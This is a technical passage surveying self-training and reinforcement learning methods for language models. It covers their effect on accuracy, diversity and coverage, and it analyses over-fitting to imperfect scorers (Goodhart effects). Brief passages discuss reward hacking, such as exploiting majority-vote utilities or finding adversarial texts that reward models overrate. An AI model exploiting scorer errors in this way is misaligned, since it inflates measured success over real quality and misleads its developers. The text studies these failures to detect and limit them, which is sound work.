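Xiong and colleagues ran a broader comparison on NuminaMath, a set of about 860,000 problems. In each round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program scored them +1 or −1. RAFT fine-tuned on the correct solutions only. RAFT++ added importance weights and PPO's clipping, which limits each token's change. Reinforce used the raw scores, and Reinforce-Rej did the same after removing every problem whose four solutions were all right or all wrong.

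The table gives average accuracy on three test sets, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

The top three methods are within 0.3 points of one another on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The paper is also unclear about how much tuning each method received. According to the text, RAFT and RAFT++ used GRPO's settings, but according to the caption of the results table, the researchers tuned every method separately. The main result, which doesn't depend on the exact ranking, is that a method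 that ignored every wrong solution came very close to GRPO and beat PPO on both models.

RAFT++ improves on RAFT because of how it reuses samples. It weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and clipping stops reinforcing the token once this ratio exceeds 1.2. When Xiong and colleagues used the weights without clipping, the training score was lower than with plain RAFT. A likely reason is that the weight grows as a token becomes more likely, so the tokens that have already gained the most are reinforced most strongly. Clipping limits this feedback, even if it seldom takes effect.

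### Why GRPO beats Reinforce

GRPO and Reinforce both use wrong solutions, but GRPO was 2.4 points better on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one component at a time, though they did this only on Llama and compared only the model's scores during training. Removing problems whose solutions were all wrong helped most, while removing those whose solutions were all right did little. Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

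When all four solutions are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them without raising that of a correct one. Weak models often produce such groups. At a success rate of 13%, 57% of groups of four are entirely wrong, compared with 6% at 50%. GRPO gives these groups no weight, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this implicit filtering explains most of its advantage over Reinforce.

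One of the paper's results doesn't fit that explanation well. Subtracting the group's average score in Reinforce also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet it didn't improve the training score and moved the model further from its starting point. If one solution in four is correct, subtracting the average gives the correct solution a weight of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5, instead of +1 and −1. So either the weights within mixed groups also matter, or the single set of runs was noisy. Removing all-wrong groups is still sensible and takes no compute beyond the sampling, but the experiment doesn't fully explain GRPO's lead.

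### Fast early progress and falling entropy

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO eventually overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of RAFT++ fell much more quickly on both models. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model stopped writing varied solutions and so had fewer new ones to learn from.

Raising the probability of a selected token lowers the probability of all the alternatives, and positive-only training does this for every token it uses. Lowering the probability of a rejected token raises the probability of the alternatives, which makes the model's outputs more varied if the rejected token was the most likely one.

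A further test supports a causal role for entropy. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, which let a token gain more probability from one batch. This mostly helps unlikely tokens, because a token with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2% under the lower limit, while one at 90% can't grow by 20% anyway. Entropy stabilised, and the training score was higher in the later rounds. A developer who prefers positive-only training can therefore slow the loss of entropy without using wrong solutions, though the test doesn't show that the change prevents loss of diversity over many rounds.

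### A later test on smaller models

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) were more critical of positive-only training. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They tested RAFT, GRPO, a version of GRPO that ignored below-average samples, and RGRA, which is GRPO without clipping or importance weights.

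Average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| GRPO, above-average samples only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| Reinforce with raw scores | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| RGRA | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |

(The paper gives 13.4% for Llama before training, but the five scores average 17.2%.)

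On the smallest model, both positive-only methods collapsed within 20 steps, producing extremely short answers. The two larger models didn't collapse, but their training scores stopped rising and their answers gradually became shorter. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential.

Their scoring may have contributed to the collapse. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned 0.1. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring solution for every problem, so when all eight were wrong, it trained on a wrong answer in the right format. GRPO's rescaling gives this small bonus as much weight as correctness. If all eight solutions are wrong and four have the right format, those four get a weight of +1, the same weight four correct solutions get when the other four are wrong and all eight have the right format. Without negative feedback, a model trained this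 way can easily learn to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues used larger models and no format bonus, and their positive-only runs didn't collapse.

The Reinforce runs also complicate the conclusion. Their raw scores were never negative, so training never directly made a wrong answer less likely, and it made well-formatted wrong answers slightly more likely. Carrino and colleagues report that this method collapsed even on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they attribute to the lack of comparison within each group. A loss with a minimum prevents endless suppression of rejected samples, but it doesn't stop a model from learning a poor solution that earns some reward.

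Clipping becomes useful when a method makes several updates per batch. RAFT++ with importance weights did badly without it. Carrino and colleagues found it unnecessary, but their method, RGRA, assumes fresh samples from the current model, so the ratio that clipping limits is always 1. The evidence that RGRA is better than GRPO is also weak. RGRA won 17 of 27 comparisons, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 12% of the time.

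### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments used mathematics problems with known answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model may behave differently because it produces more correct solutions from the start. In the experiments of Carrino and colleagues, the 0.5-billion-parameter model differed most sharply from the others, which suggests that positive-only training is riskiest on very weak models. Singh and colleagues used larger models, and positive-only training improved MATH scores slightly more on the large version of PaLM 2 (6.34 points) than on the small one (5.94). They did not run a policy gradient on the same models, so their results don't show whether the gap between the methods changes with size.

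Another problem is that some models improve almost regardless of the score. In 2025, researchers found that some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random, in line with the gains from meaningless rewards noted in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. This shouldn't happen in the simplest version of either method. If the score r is independent of the output, then

E[r · ∇ log p(y | x)] = E[r] · E[∇ log p(y | x)] = 0,

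because the average gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero. Fine-tuning on a random subset of the model's own outputs likewise has the base model as its target.

Sampling temperature and clipping can produce a gain even when the score adds no information. Many experiments draw samples at a temperature of 0.7. After training on all of them, with no selection, the model behaves at temperature 1 as it used to at 0.7. In the earlier example with 50 decisions, that alone would raise accuracy from 36% to 83%. Clipping can also favour outputs that were already likely. In both cases, the gain comes from better use of what the model had already learned.

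The size of a Qwen model's improvement is therefore poor evidence that selection worked. RAFT raised Qwen's average by 28.7 points in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but they did no run with random scores to show how much of that came from the answer key. Differences between methods trained in the same way are more informative, particularly when they also appear on Llama. For example, RAFT++ scored slightly below GRPO on both models. A developer can check their own setup by training another copy on randomly chosen samples, with the same number per prompt and the same temperature, and attributing only the gain over that copy to the utility.

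### Restart from the base model or continue

After each round, a developer can continue training the current model or restart from the base model and fine-tune it on the new samples. In both cases the latest model generates the samples, so restarting doesn't discard the progress made in earlier rounds.

Singh and colleagues restart to limit drift from the base model. They compared the options by training one version of PaLM 2 on APPS, a set of programming problems. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. This is direct evidence that restarting can preserve more general ability, though it comes from one model and one pair of tasks.

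In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) also restart by default. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write emails, reviews and other texts in the style of a particular user. A larger model scored each output by its similarity to the text the user had written, and only outputs with the maximum score entered the training set. After three rounds, the average score was 14.5% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that restarting can work outside mathematics and programming, but the gain came from the whole method, so it is weak evidence about the effect of restarting itself.

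Continuing training from the current model each round also works. Xiong and colleagues did this for well over 100 rounds, and both models' accuracy rose steadily. Le Roux and colleagues did the same, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH kept improving over several rounds. Neither paper compares this with restarting or tests whether the models lost ability on unrelated tasks.

The amount of training in each round should usually decide whether to continue from the latest model or restart from the base model. Suppose one round can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most four, and the base model is right 5% of the time. Continuing could raise this to 17%, 46% and 77% over three rounds. Restarting could never raise it above 17%, however good the samples became. Restarting therefore requires enough training per round to reproduce all the earlier progress, which is practical for three large rounds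 but not for 100 small ones.

The guarantee on the average score favours continuing for a similar reason. The average score is guaranteed to improve whenever the new model fits the selected samples better than the model that generated them. Continued training starts from the generating model, so any improvement in fit is enough, whereas a restarted model starts with a worse fit and has to overtake the generating model first. The evidence favours restarting when there are a few large rounds and other abilities matter. With many small rounds, a developer has to continue, and should regularly test the model on unrelated tasks to detect drift.

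### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies apply selection to whole models instead of single outputs. Each step works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model and add small random noise to the weights of each. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where θ stands for the current weights, σ sets the size of the noise and εᵢ is random.
2. Have every copy answer the same prompts, and compute its average utility.
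3. Standardise the N results, so that better-than-average copies have a positive score zᵢ and the others a negative one.
4. Move the weights towards the noise of the better copies:

θ_new = θ + (α / Nσ) · Σ zᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the step size.

If adding some noise to the weights gives 52% accuracy and subtracting the same noise gives 48%, the step moves the weights in the direction of the added noise. The method needs only the noisy copies' outputs and scores, so it doesn't compute gradients through the network, which saves a lot of memory.

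Researchers who use evolution strategies on language models claim that the method is more stable than reinforcement learning and less prone to reward hacking. The mechanism gives some support to the claim about stability. The update contains no log-probability, so it can't push endlessly on rejected samples, and it has no importance weights that could grow out of control. Standardising the scores also limits the size of each step.

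Training can avoid collapse and still learn inefficiently, because a step of limited length can go in a useless direction. If a copy answers 200 prompts and is right about half the time, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. When the copies' true accuracies differ by only one point, much of their ranking is luck. Using the same prompts for every copy removes part of this noise. Adding more prompts or copies reduces it further but requires more sampling.

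The argument for less reward hacking is weaker. Averaging over many noisy copies penalises an exploit that works only at one exact setting of the weights, but many exploits also work at nearby settings. With majority vote as the utility, a copy that answers 1 more often agrees with itself more often and gets a higher score, so the update moves the model towards answering 1, as a policy gradient did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. A method can also look safer because it has raised the utility less. A fair test would train both methods to the same measured utility, then compare their output quality using a check that neither used in training.

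## Repeating the loop: gains, overfitting and loss of diversity

A second round starts from a better model, so it can collect solutions to problems that the base model never solved. It also trains the model on its own output again, which can make that output less varied and overfit the model to the training prompts.

### ReST-EM, round by round

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. Newer models have long since surpassed its scores, but how those scores changed from round to round is still informative. The training prompts were 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, for totals of about 240,000 and 150,000.

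Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the large model scored 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the method raised test accuracy by 5.6 points for a smaller coding model and 6.4 for the large one. Nearly all of this gain came from the first round, and the second made the models worse on both APPS and HumanEval, the separate programming test.

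Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH and every round reuses the same ones. The growing gap between training and test accuracy supports this. But they ran each experiment only once, and the noise between runs may be large. In another test, a model trained on 4,000 MATH questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000.

Singh and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples in the first round could replace the later rounds. On MATH, one round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, against 41.9% for three ordinary rounds, so repetition helped a little beyond the extra data. The samples covered only about 5,000 of the 7,500 questions, since the model produced no correct solution to the rest. Accuracy improved at every level of difficulty, and most on problems that the base model solved between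 25% and 75% of the time.

These few rounds did not obviously narrow the model. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8%. Training on MATH raised scores on GSM8K, and neither MATH nor APPS training caused a large drop on any of the 23 varied tasks in Big-Bench Hard.

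### How many rounds are useful

No single number of rounds is right in general, partly because papers use "round" for very different amounts of work. Xiong and colleagues trained for more than 100 rounds with rising accuracy, but each round used only 4,096 samples. One ReST-EM round on MATH used as many samples as 59 of theirs. They also had about 860,000 problems to draw on, so 100 rounds of 1,024 problems needed only 12% of the set. The number of passes over the same prompts is a better guide than the number of rounds.

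Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what many passes can do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, using 128 problems per step, so 450 steps amounted to about 29 passes. They tested the model on the training problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, other problems |
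|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model improved almost equally on the training problems and on unseen ones. Over the next 300, it gained 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the unseen ones, and pass@256 fell on both. GRPO also learns from wrong solutions, so positive-only training may not follow the same schedule. Still, the pattern resembles ReST-EM's on APPS, and in both cases a developer watching only the training score would have trained for too long. Once accuracy on unseen problems levels off, new prompts are likely to help more than another pass over the old ones.

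### Losing diversity when every sample is correct

Suppose a prompt has two equally good solutions and the model writes each half the time. Repeating the loop tends to eliminate one of them, even though every sample is correct and selection therefore favours neither.

Let each round train on m selected samples for the prompt, and suppose the model refits them exactly, so that it writes each solution as often as it appears among the m. Now draw two outputs from the refitted model. With probability 1/m, both copy the same selected sample and are therefore identical. Otherwise they copy two different selected samples, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model did. So, on average,

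chance that two draws differ after a round = (1 − 1/m) · (chance before the round).

With m = 4, each round leaves three quarters of the diversity. The chance that two draws differ starts at 50% and is down to 2.8% after ten rounds, which is about 6% of the original. Population geneticists use the same calculation for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. The table gives the share of the original diversity that is left:

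| Selected samples per prompt | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 73% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 32 | 91% | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Rare solutions disappear first. If 5% of the model's correct solutions use a certain method, there is an 81% chance that none of four selected samples will use it, and after an exact refit to those samples the model never uses it again. Accuracy on the prompt is 100% throughout, so the disappearance does not show in the training score. It may not show in an average over prompts either, because the surviving solution varies at random from one prompt to the next.

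The main assumption is an exact refit, which a real network doesn't achieve. If each round moves the model only halfway towards the proportions in the sample, the factor becomes 1 − 0.25/m, and ten rounds with m = 4 leave 52% of the diversity. Using new prompts each round also helps, because the model doesn't keep resampling its answers to the same questions. Methods lost on one prompt may return through generalisation if they survive on others. Restarting from the base model is not enough on its own, since the latest model still generates the samples.

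A developer can also keep the selected samples from all earlier rounds in the training set. With m = 4, this leaves 65% of the diversity after ten rounds, and diversity never falls below 64%, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Alternatively, the developer can keep only one copy of each distinct solution. With ten samples per prompt, this leaves 98% of the diversity after ten rounds instead of 35%, because both solutions almost always appear and each round resets them to equal shares. However, the developer needs a way to recognise the same solution in different words, and an odd solution becomes as common as the usual one.

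### When selection has a slight preference

A small preference in the utility can remove variety even with unlimited samples. For example, suppose an image model asked for a dog draws a retriever half the time, and raters accept 60% of the retriever pictures and 50% of the others. Each round of filtering then multiplies the odds of a retriever by 1.2. If the model fits the accepted pictures exactly, retrievers make up 55% of its dog pictures after one round, 86% after ten and 99% after 25.

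Mixing in some original data stops this. If 20% of each training set comes from a fixed collection in which half the dogs are retrievers, their share settles at 66%. *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises proofs that self-training remains stable if every round includes a fixed share of real data (Bertrand et al., 2024), and that the error stays bounded if the training set accumulates all earlier data, real and generated (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024). Without either measure, models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose rare patterns, which researchers call model collapse.

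Mitchell also ran an experiment in which the utility was the variety of the text itself. For each position i in a document of n words, let Λᵢ be the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. The estimated entropy, in bits per word, is

n · log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ).

Repetitive text has long matches with the text before it, so its Λ values are large and its estimate is low. The calculation needs no language model.

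In each of six rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 80 documents, and Mitchell fine-tuned it on 40 of them. One run chose the 40 at random, another chose those with the highest entropy according to the model's own token probabilities, and a third used the text estimate. At the end, the documents averaged 0.79 bits per word with random selection, 1.16 with token probabilities and 1.43 with the text estimate. Compared with random selection, the text estimate gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences and 19% less repetition. Selecting by token probabilities didn't significantly improve either measure. After one round of fine-tuning, the model's entropy was nearly the same for every document, so it gave little basis for ranking them.

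The text filter slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The documents it picked from the starting model averaged 3.98 bits per word, compared with 1.43 at the end. The filter also didn't help on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, where accuracy fell from 73% to about 65% in all three runs. The experiment was small, with 40 training documents per round and one run per filter. The significance tests compare documents from single runs, so they don't show how much repeated runs would vary, though a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same ranking. The estimate is also limited for mathematics or code because it measures repetition within a document, so a model that writes the same varied proof every time would score well.

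### How reinforcement learning can collapse despite a KL penalty

Resampling removes diversity by chance, but Dymetman describes a different cause in reinforcement learning on pass/fail scores. These scores don't reward variety, so only the KL penalty favours the filtered model over one that repeats a single solution. Diversity loss starts when the network can't represent the filtered model.

His example has five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the filtered model gives 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β maximises

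pass rate − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model).

Dymetman compares four candidates, and the table lists this objective's value for each at two penalty strengths. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the candidate into the filtered model.

| Candidate | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
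| Filtered model mixed with 7% wrong outputs | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| 88% on one correct output, the rest spread out | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| The same correct output every time | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model ranks first in both columns. If the network can't represent it, the ranking of the other candidates matters. At β = 0.1, the second candidate is the best of these and keeps nearly all the variety. At β = 0.01, the best is a model that always produces the same output, because the pass rate outweighs everything else.

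Real networks may often be in this position. A model can repeat one solution by learning only the next token at each step, but to match the filtered model it has to coordinate its choices across the whole output so that every correct solution keeps its proper share of the probability.

The five-output example only ranks candidates, so Dymetman also optimised a tiny model to show the collapse happening. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. In both cases, it rarely produced the six other correct sequences, which make up about half of the filtered model's output.

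Even a version that could represent the filtered model collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually. Dymetman calls his conclusion about larger models a qualitative prediction, not a proof.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples avoids this mechanism because it minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(filtered model ‖ trained model). This divergence becomes very large if the trained model almost never produces a solution that the filtered model produces. The trained model therefore has to cover all the correct solutions, even if it also produces some wrong ones. In the three-token example, the best fit by this measure keeps the variety, but only 39% of its outputs are correct, compared with 35% for the base model. Large language models are far less restricted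 than this toy model, so they should lose less accuracy by covering all the correct solutions.

### Training towards the filtered model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this trade-off on a real task. Dymetman is also one of the authors. Their method, α-DPG, trains towards the filtered model and uses a setting α to move between the two directions of KL divergence. For a correct output y, the weight on the update is, apart from a constant and an upper limit,

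(filtered model's probability of y / current model's probability of y)^(1 − α).

Wrong outputs get a weight of zero before the method subtracts a group average. Suppose the filtered model writes a certain proof 4% of the time and the current model writes it 1% of the time. With α = 0.25, this proof gets a weight of 2.8, while a proof that the current model writes four times as often as the filtered model gets 0.35. With α = 0.999, both weights are almost exactly 1, and the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning on a pass/fail score.

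In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model was trained on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested on 200 others. The proof checker makes it unlikely that a lucky answer counts as correct. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it by pass@16. With α = 0.25, the trained model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still clearly beat the starting model at pass@1. Models trained with α close to 1 matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning and generally had somewhat better coverage.

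The counts of solved problems show the same trade-off. Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 turned many medium and hard problems into easy ones, but the model could no longer solve some others within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, the model improved on fewer problems and lost the ability to solve only three. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote 16 identical proofs. These results come from one model and one kind of task. Training with low values of α is also unstable without the upper limit on the weights.

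A single exact filter preserves variety because it keeps the base model's proportions among correct solutions. The loop of sampling and fine-tuning loses variety because it replaces those proportions with the proportions in a handful of samples, then filters the new model instead of the base model. If a correct solution is lost by chance in the second round, nothing in the third round corrects for the loss. α-DPG always compares the current model with the base model, so a correct solution that has become too rare gets a larger weight whenever it appears. Even a single round isn't exact, since Kruszewski and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a finite pool of filtered samples can over-fit that pool.

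### Whether training reduces what a model can solve

The wider dispute began when Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tested several model families, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

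A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming tasks, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones.

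Guessing by the base model doesn't explain most of the effect, although the hand checks of solutions covered few problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result was similar for programming problems, where it is harder to pass a full set of tests by luck.

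The decline is also not inevitable, as their own comparison of six algorithms shows. On the 821 unseen competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained models' ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's 96.2%. The GRPO figures here come from step 150, before the larger losses in the earlier table. Kruszewski and colleagues then raised pass@256 above the starting model's by changing the divergence. Another method in their comparison, which trains directly for pass@k, also improved coverage but left pass@1 largely unchanged.

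Whether training can go beyond the base model is harder to settle. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. Kruszewski and colleagues agree with Yue and colleagues, and describe reinforcement learning on correctness checks as reweighting behaviour that the base model already has.

Part of the disagreement comes from how ability is measured. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so "can't solve" means "didn't solve in k attempts". Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. The chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 0.3% to 92%. One researcher could call this result a new ability and another could call it amplification. Either way, the change is useful to a developer who can run a few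 hundred attempts.

As of 2026, there is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness can reduce coverage, especially after many steps on the same problems, and some evidence that other objectives can avoid this. It is still unclear what repeated positive-only selection does over dozens of rounds. ReST-EM's higher pass@k was measured over only a few rounds, and RAFT++'s entropy fell quickly, which is a reason to expect trouble in longer runs.

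### What to measure after each round

Pass@k at a large k is the most direct measure of lost coverage. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Yue and Kruszewski and their colleagues both draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With 16 samples, 2 of them correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 45%. A developer should calculate it on problems outside the training set and compare every round with the base model, since a loss of one point per round is easy to miss.

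A count of distinct correct solutions can reveal a loss of diversity earlier than pass@k, which doesn't change while at least one correct solution survives. For each prompt, a developer can take pairs of correct samples and record how often they differ in method. This frequency shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/m in the calculation above. Kruszewski and colleagues applied a version of this measure to the steps in each proof and the earlier theorems it relied on. Models with more varied proofs generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

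Entropy is easier to log, but it can't replace the other measures. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's, so the extra randomness did not restore the missing solutions.

Tests of unrelated abilities are worth running too, since the second APPS round hurt HumanEval as well as APPS. If accuracy on unseen problems stalls while training accuracy rises, the developer should stop or add prompts. If coverage falls, several changes have some experimental support:

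- Drawing more samples per prompt. Yue and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 32 and saw slightly better pass@k at large k, although the base model still won in the end.
- Limiting how many solutions each easy problem contributes, as ReST-EM did with its cap of 10. Singh and colleagues used the cap to keep the data varied but didn't test it separately.
- Adding a KL penalty, where the evidence conflicts. A strong penalty of 0.1 preserved coverage in the Lean experiments. A penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same in Yue and colleagues' test and made pass@128 much lower.
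- Training on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat its base model at every k they plotted. Singh and colleagues likewise got better results from the small PaLM 2 model by training it on the large model's solutions instead of its own.

The last option is no longer self-training, and it requires a stronger model. If none is available, a developer can return to an earlier round's weights and continue with new prompts and the correct solutions saved from every round so far.

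## Over-fitting to the selection criterion

Selecting the highest-scoring outputs favors good outputs, but also outputs whose scores are too high. As a result, measured utility rises more than actual quality. The size of this gap depends mainly on how large the scoring errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

### Selection under noise

Let V be an output's true quality and X the scoring error, so the measured utility is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 samples has an average measured utility of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50.

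Its true quality is lower. For normal variables, the average true quality at a measured utility of u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

With equal variances this is u/2, because V and X contribute equally to the sum. The best of 16 samples therefore looks 2.50 standard deviations of quality better than average but is only 1.25 better. If the error variance were nine times the quality variance, it would look 5.6 standard deviations better but be only 0.56 better.

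Noise of this kind exaggerates the gain, but stricter selection still helps. With equal variances, the best of 256 samples appears about 4.0 better but is actually about 2.0 better.

The average score of the selected samples should never be reported as the gain from training. Those samples were selected partly because errors raised their scores, and with a pass/fail check they all score 1 whether or not training helps. They also don't show what the trained model will write.

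Measuring the gain requires both fresh outputs from the trained model and a different scorer. If the errors are random, as when a tired rater misjudges a text, the model can't learn them, and new ratings of its outputs will show a gain of 1.25 at most. But if a metric consistently overrates long translations, the model can learn to write long translations, and the same metric will still show 2.50 on fresh outputs.

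### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so very large values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when scoring errors have such a tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

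One of their theorems covers a filter that keeps every output with U of at least t. It has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. For large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does, so a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

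Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t rises. The outputs that clear a very high threshold are no better, on average, than the base model's ordinary outputs.

For example, keep V standard normal, but let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Numerical integration gives:

| Threshold | Outputs that pass | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
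| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.013% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.0008% | 0.06 |

An output can reach 10 through exceptional quality or a large error. A standard normal V almost never exceeds 9, while an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 outputs, so nearly every output that passes does so because of a large error. With the normal errors from before, outputs that reach 10 would be at least 5 better than average. The decline starts well before the filter keeps only the top 1%. Raising n in best-of-n has the same effect, since the winner comes from a smaller top fraction of outputs.

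A limit on KL divergence also fails to prevent over-fitting when the errors in the score have heavy tails. In this example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising that rate to once in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats and adds about 1.5 to the average score, with no gain in quality. One round of best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, so it can't produce this millionfold increase unless n is at least a million.

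The result reverses when errors have light enough tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit if Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero and V is independent of X and has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses were close to normally distributed, and so were one model's scores for random text. The other model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial texts, but found only modest scores. These texts were so improbable that a chatbot changed to write the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13 nats and raise its average reward by about 0.02. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed too, though they couldn't search all possible texts.

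Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the errors depend on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have normal errors with mean zero, and all other outputs have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass approaches a fixed value. The paper gives this value as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range need smaller errors to pass.

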